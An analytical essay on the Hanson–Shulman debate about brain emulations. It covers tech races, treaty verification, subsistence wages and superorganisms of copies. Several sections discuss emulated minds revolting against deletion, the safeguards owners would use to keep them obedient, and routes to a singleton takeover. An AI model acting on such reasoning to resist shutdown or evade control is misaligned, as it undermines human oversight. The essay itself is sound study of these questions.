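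Hanson developed his side a week later in the post "Total Tech Wars". He argued that any new technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a war. If a substantial group believes that its opponents want total victory, it will refuse to cooperate, and its opponents will have to respond in kind. He asked why emulation should be more warlike than other technologies that lower costs, and noted that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races because they overestimate the advantage of being first. He allowed one exception. If a group made the last breakthrough in modelling the brain when computers were already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth, and it might turn that into military power if it thought it was at war. Shulman and Sandberg later analysed this situation, which is called a hardware overhang.

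Yudkowsky objected to the word "war". Whether a technology lets the winner take all is a fact about the technology, he wrote, and it doesn't settle what the winner will do. He distinguished three kinds of technological landscape:

| Landscape | If participants share their advances | If they keep them secret |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | The leader makes only a small part of the progress and can't dominate | One participant pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates |
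| With cliffs | One further discovery can still give someone the option of taking over | The same |

Expecting a war can bring it about only in the steep landscape, because that is the only one where the outcome depends on whether people share. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in the cliff category. Hanson replied that a claim so far outside human experience needed a very good additional argument, which he was still waiting for.

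Shulman's scenario fits the steep landscape best, since the leader in it wins by compounding an advantage it doesn't share. Hanson's warning therefore applies to Shulman more than to Yudkowsky. A firm has good reason to sell its ems early if it expects others to trade, but to hoard them if it expects to be conquered. But Hanson also concedes much of what Shulman needed, because his warning implies that the peaceful outcome depends on every leading project trusting the others.

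### Treaties

Shulman told Hanson that an unstable race for a winner-take-all technology calls for either treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leader's motives, and he preferred treaties. Some enthusiasts for machine intelligence had argued that regulation would fail because countries compete, citing the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how software as capable as skilled humans differs from the nuclear case.

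Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI is harder to control. Deterrence lets states tolerate another nuclear power, whereas an intelligence explosion anywhere would expose every state to domination or a catastrophic accident. Competition makes accidents more likely, because the states that worry least about safety move fastest. But AI is enormously useful, so it would be hard to win support for a ban. Hanson had similarly said that ems, unlike nuclear weapons, have uses beyond war.

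Verification is the other difficulty. Nuclear programmes need rare materials and large, recognisable plants, but Shulman and Armstrong noted that AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both throughout a country. Punishment afterwards wouldn't work either, because a state that cheated successfully could become too strong to punish. Shulman's kind of explosion might be somewhat easier to detect, because it starts with an immense amount of hardware. But inspectors would have to find out what the data centres were running as well as count them, and each gain in efficiency would let a smaller installation do the same work.

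Current writers on arms control face the same problems. War on the Rocks treats the nuclear comparison as a source of methods, and warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes debate over whether AI as capable as people would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. Spreading destructive power would worry governments too, but it is closer to Hanson's leaky world than to Shulman's singleton.

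### Leads, leaks and governments in 2026

Today's race to build language models shows how long a lead can last in a valuable kind of software. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best downloadable model about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) finds a longer gap in cybersecurity. Both gaps are within the year that Hanson allowed the leader. They are also consistent with Shulman's argument, which needed a lead of only months, but a few months' lead is much less of an advantage at the present pace of progress than it would be in the intelligence explosion he described.

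Some of the catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026), an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the practice in their terms of use. Distillation supports Hanson's expectation that sales would bring leaks, and it weakens Yudkowsky's point about selling services while keeping the code private. An em would be harder to copy this way, because customers could train a language model on its writing but couldn't reconstruct the scanned brain from that writing.

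Shulman's scenario of a firm that keeps its best workers for its own use has some support. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The gap between open and public models therefore understates the true lead. However, the employees' stated reason for holding models back was safety rather than a plan to compound an advantage. At least two companies are in this position, and both still sell weaker models, which broadly fits Hanson's argument that firms would find the revenue irresistible.

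Governments have intervened without taking ownership. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July, less than three weeks later. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. Shulman was right that a government would not leave such firms alone, but so far he has been wrong about nationalisation. However, he was predicting what a president would do on understanding that a firm was about to put most human workers out of a job and upset the balance of power, and the temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's models was a response to a much smaller threat.

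## What would keep copied minds obedient

The firm or state that owned the ems would depend on them for almost all work, including guarding the servers they ran on. Shulman and Hanson disagreed about why the ems would obey. Shulman started from Hanson's own account of how little the ems would earn.

### Wages at subsistence

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and meets someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She should agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can even start out owing the price of its own brain and body, if lawyers earn enough to repay the loan. If even a few lawyers reason this way, they will keep adding copies until the pay of every contract lawyer, human or em, falls close to the lowest wage any of them will accept. A large share of the profession would then be copies of the person who accepts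 that wage.

Few people today would work for a subsistence wage, which for an em is just enough to rent its hardware. But lenders would seek out the few who would, and those few would multiply. Hanson expected the same selection to favour ems who don't much mind when a copy runs out of money and its landlord "evicts" it from its hardware. Such an em might consider the loss little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Humans who owned shares or other capital could get richer even as their wages collapsed.

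Hanson didn't expect ems to take this wealth by force. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they have tall friends, and they know some other group might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommended letting ems live and trade among humans, and warned against treating them as property. However, ems would have a motive for violence that short people lack, because they would expect to die if they fell behind on the rent.

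### The Alices and the Bobs

Shulman built his second guest post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", around that motive. An em on a subsistence wage can't afford thousands of hours of training, so an investor pays for one em to study and then copies it. The copies outbid untrained ems for hardware. Copies of an em that is even slightly more productive can replace their competitors throughout a line of work, until copies of a better-trained em replace them.

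In Shulman's example, one of Google's server farms houses millions of programmers, all copied from a template named Alice and all expert in the same programming language. A new language comes into use, and ems copied from a template named Bob offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them all. Shulman asked whether they would accept eviction or use politics and violence to get the capital they needed to survive. They could look for allies among the many other ems who also expected to be evicted.

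His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Competition holds ems without capital at subsistence, and better-trained ems keep displacing them.
2. Most ems therefore expect their owners or landlords to delete them before long.
3. Ems have the numbers, the skills and probably the weapons, which matter more in a conflict than legal title to property.
4. Human owners will therefore lose their wealth unless someone can reliably make ems accept deletion, by force or by shaping what they want.
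5. Anyone who can do that can also use obedient ems to build a singleton.

So either the human owners lose their wealth or a singleton is feasible, and Hanson had denied both.

The third step could happen through income redistribution, without a massacre. In the comments under Hanson's scenario, Shulman noted that modern societies commonly redistribute income. If a society of ems shared its income equally, each human would get less than it costs to keep a human alive.

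### Prosperous minorities and genocide

Hanson asked in the same thread what kind of social science led his critics to expect a poor majority to exterminate a rich minority. Shulman answered that most genocides of the previous hundred years had "involved the expropriation and murder of a disproportionately prosperous minority group". He linked to *World on Fire*, Amy Chua's book about the hatred that rich ethnic minorities can attract. The Holocaust and the Armenian genocide broadly fit his description, but his claim about most genocides seems wrong.

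Harff (2003) listed 37 episodes of genocide and political mass murder that began between 1955 and 2001 in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*. She classified 25 of them purely as politicide, in which the killers choose their victims mainly for political opposition. Her table doesn't record the victims' wealth, but Guatemala's Mayan villagers and Iraq's rural Kurds were not prosperous minorities. The claim doesn't hold under a narrower definition of genocide either. Harff classified only five episodes purely as genocide: Burma in 1978, Burundi in 1988 and 1993, Bosnia, and Rwanda in 1994. The Tutsi of Rwanda come closest to Shulman's description, but the Rohingya of Burma and the Hutu of Burundi were mostly poor and had little power.

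There is better evidence for the weaker claim that wealth may attract violence without being its usual cause. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (2011) found that ethnic groups much richer or much poorer than the national average were more likely to experience civil war than groups near it. Shulman's argument doesn't depend on the history, because the Alices' motive is that they are about to die.

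### "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap"

Hanson replied the next day that people with ordinary personalities in poor cultures have accepted mass slavery, starvation, and the killing of slaves and old people who could no longer work. Most of those cultures were not totalitarian. He thought rich societies regard death differently because their wealth allows it.

He also expected lenders to plan for trouble, and suggested six safeguards. Owners could fit em bodies with devices that track and disable them. They could introduce improved versions gradually, so that displaced ems would find it hard to rebel at the same time, and keep copies that would become obsolete together off neighbouring hardware. They could train each clan, meaning all the copies of one person, for several kinds of work, so that the clan would outlast any one of those jobs. They could choose ems with no record of revolt,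 even in simulated uprisings. They could also make other copies of the same em the owners who shut ems down.

If that was not enough, ems who were not slaves might demand a guaranteed retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual reality, before they accepted a loan. Hanson added that cultures able to avoid such guarantees without frequent revolts would have a competitive advantage.

Hanson's historical examples are less reassuring than he suggested. Many of the people he described submitted because they were weak or scattered, whereas the Alices are millions of skilled workers who think alike and can see the eviction coming. But an em can't resist eviction by refusing to leave a rented server, because the owner can stop the program. Rebels would have to start earlier and win over the ems who run the servers or command the robots. Hanson's safeguards are meant to prevent such coordination,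 and they might well work.

### From eviction to a singleton

Shulman agreed that such methods could work and said he had already discussed two of them, the disabling devices and the testing. He argued that Hanson's scenario needed powerful means of control, which a government could also use. He asked how likely Hanson thought it was that a secret, "Stalinesque" government project with a six-month lead would use those means to establish a singleton. Hanson had written that everyone should agree to avoid such a project, and Shulman didn't see how an agreement among bloggers could justify a probability below 1%.

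Hanson gave no number in the printed exchange. He answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers check work histories, and that neither practice leads to a totalitarian world government. He asked Shulman to explain how one would arise. Shulman said he had a detailed model of the politics of em societies and the logistics of setting up a singleton, but that explaining it would take several posts.

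Enough control over ems to evict them is not generally enough to create a singleton with them. Eviction requires one group at a time to leave without a fight while everyone else supports the rules. Staggered releases and scattered hardware make this easier by keeping ems divided, and training a clan for several jobs gives it less reason to fight. A project trying to take over the world needs its ems to act together, in secret, and probably against the law, and it can't call outside police if they mutiny.

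A project that can test whether ems will accept their own deletion could probably also test whether they will stay loyal to it. It could choose a handful of people to scan from a whole nation, whereas an employer in a competitive market has to take whoever is most productive. The fifth step of Shulman's argument is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is plausible for a state that picks its ems for loyalty. The state would still need enough of a lead to use them before its rivals have ems of their own.

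The tests also raise a moral problem. In Shulman's version, the project runs some copies "to destruction". Yudkowsky had already complained that an economist should at least mention when a corporate plan involves "torture and murder". Hanson saw nothing obviously unethical about experimenting on a willing em. But if the original consents and a copy changes its mind halfway through, the project has to override the copy or stop the test.

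Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether people alive today would want the future Hanson predicted. Shulman cited an earlier post by Hanson, which argued that selfish people making deals among themselves would favour their own interests over those of future generations. Shulman thought such people would agree to prevent the competition Hanson expected. Hanson answered that anyone who could save some capital would gain enormously from unrestrained em growth. This is true only if the savers keep their capital, and Shulman had already questioned whether they would.

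### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related ems whose members willingly accept deletion for the group's shared aims. He thus dropped the assumption that ems would have to be forced to accept it.

Human productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save an em's state at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for work that takes less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, make the best student the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could try software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery, most of which would leave the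 copies impaired or mentally ill. Because its members wouldn't copy themselves without permission, it could profit from its improvements without relying on courts to stop piracy.

These methods are incompatible with the retirement Hanson offered. If running costs are proportional to speed and retired ems run at a thousandth of working speed, an em that retires after years of work costs almost nothing to keep. But a server that starts a new copy every hour produces 8,760 retirees a year, and running them at that speed would take nearly nine more servers for each year of work. Storing them without running them would be cheaper, but few people would consider that retirement.

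Shulman thought some people already had suitable views. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who takes the first view might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than losing the memory of an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country. A purely selfish em would also have a reason to encourage such attitudes, because if it is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, it will want them to care about each other.

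In a market where wages barely cover rent, even a small productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid ems who wanted to live. A country could forbid superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, it might fall far behind its rivals within months.

He also gave a military example in which two powers can each destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. That prospect would deter ordinary people, but Shulman wrote that for a superorganism the loss would be no worse than the routine deletion and replacement of its members. Recovering from a 90% loss takes a little over three doublings, or between about three weeks and three months at the growth rates Hanson forecast. Those rates depend on working factories and power stations, though, and retaliation would destroy many of them. A superorganism that didn't mind losing members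 could still mind losing its hardware, so deterrence would weaken but not disappear.

### Joint inspection and existential risk

Shulman's most hopeful proposal was to use the same abilities to enforce treaties. Suppose two governments distrust each other and each is staffed by a different superorganism. They could form inspection teams of copies from both sides and run them inside a program whose code anyone could read. Every member would see the same evidence and could raise the alarm independently. The program would allow only short public messages, so that inspectors could not hide codes in them, and would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state. Each government could then open its most secret sites without fear that the inspectors would carry away what they learned. Shulman thought that many superorganisms could join such a system until it amounted to a singleton.

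Superorganisms could therefore raise or lower existential risk, Bostrom's term for threats that would wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. They make a singleton easier to form, including one with terrible values. But a singleton could stop a competition in which each group must accept riskier changes to its ems' minds or be driven out of the market, until nothing that humans value is left. Shulman recommended choosing and testing the first ems with great care, because the later ones would descend from them.

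### Hanson's critique

Hanson (2011) answered Shulman's paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that copies of one highly trained em would find it easier to coordinate, but denied that this would lead to much more coordination on larger scales. He eventually linked to this answer in the comments on *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a LessWrong post whose author was mystified that he had ignored the paper.

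He observed that people within a team or firm tend to share values more than people across a nation or the world. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values can drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences may be expensive. Even if more shared values were worth the cost, they would lead to somewhat larger organisations, not a world government. Hanson made a related point in 1994, guessing that an em with a million copies would try even harder to be different from them.

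Hanson also argued that repeatedly restarting one template would slow innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to combine in one mind. A template that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist in that job. Shulman had allowed for new snapshots once an em had learned something, which partly answers this objection. But each specialist then becomes a separate template whose loyalty the group has to test, which adds to the cost of testing, Hanson's first objection.

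Finally, Hanson thought that contracts and property rights could provide most of the same gains. An em could agree before copying that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay. Ems would already need property rights to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other clans, so applying those rights within a clan would cost little extra. This argument is strongest for work that lasts months or years. It is weaker for copies that live for an hour, because a group whose members end their own runs doesn't need a landlord to enforce payment, and the retirement Hanson suggested would be ruinously expensive.

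Hanson had the stronger argument about how large superorganisms would grow. Competition may well favour ems who accept deletion, but this doesn't imply that a single clan will absorb the others. Shulman's route to a singleton didn't depend on such a takeover, since several superorganisms could form one by treaty. Hanson did not discuss the inspection teams.

### If emulation does not come first

A reader in a LessWrong discussion of the critique complained that both men assumed ems would matter economically, when other kinds of machine intelligence would probably arrive first. The reply was apparently Shulman's, since its author explained the paper's purpose. He wrote that he did not assume emulation would come first and thought it probably would not. The paper examined what would follow if it did, and some of its arguments applied more widely.

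That forecast has held up well so far. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while language models already do part of the research at the companies that build them. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a working emulation would also need to capture how each connection behaves. Hanson's 2008 estimate of two to six decades extends to 2068. He later mentioned both emulation and full human-level AI as possibilities for the next 70 years' worth of innovation, in the post *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*.

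The wage argument doesn't depend on emulation. If software can do all of a lawyer's work and people can copy it freely, lawyers' pay will fall towards the cost of running it. The redistribution argument also applies to such software if societies ever give it a claim to income. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) considered digital minds in general and warned that some could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. Equal shares could then impoverish humans even if every machine obeyed the law.

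The eviction argument is less certain to apply to other AI systems, which might not share the fear of death that ems would inherit from humans. Developers already start many copies of a language model from the same saved version and end them when the work is done, much as Shulman imagined. They can also train a single model on records of many copies' work, which weakens Hanson's objection that separate specialists would be hard to combine. But an emulation project could begin with someone whose character was already known to friends and colleagues of several decades. Developers of other AI systems have to train in the motives they want, and they depend much more on tests to find out whether they have succeeded.
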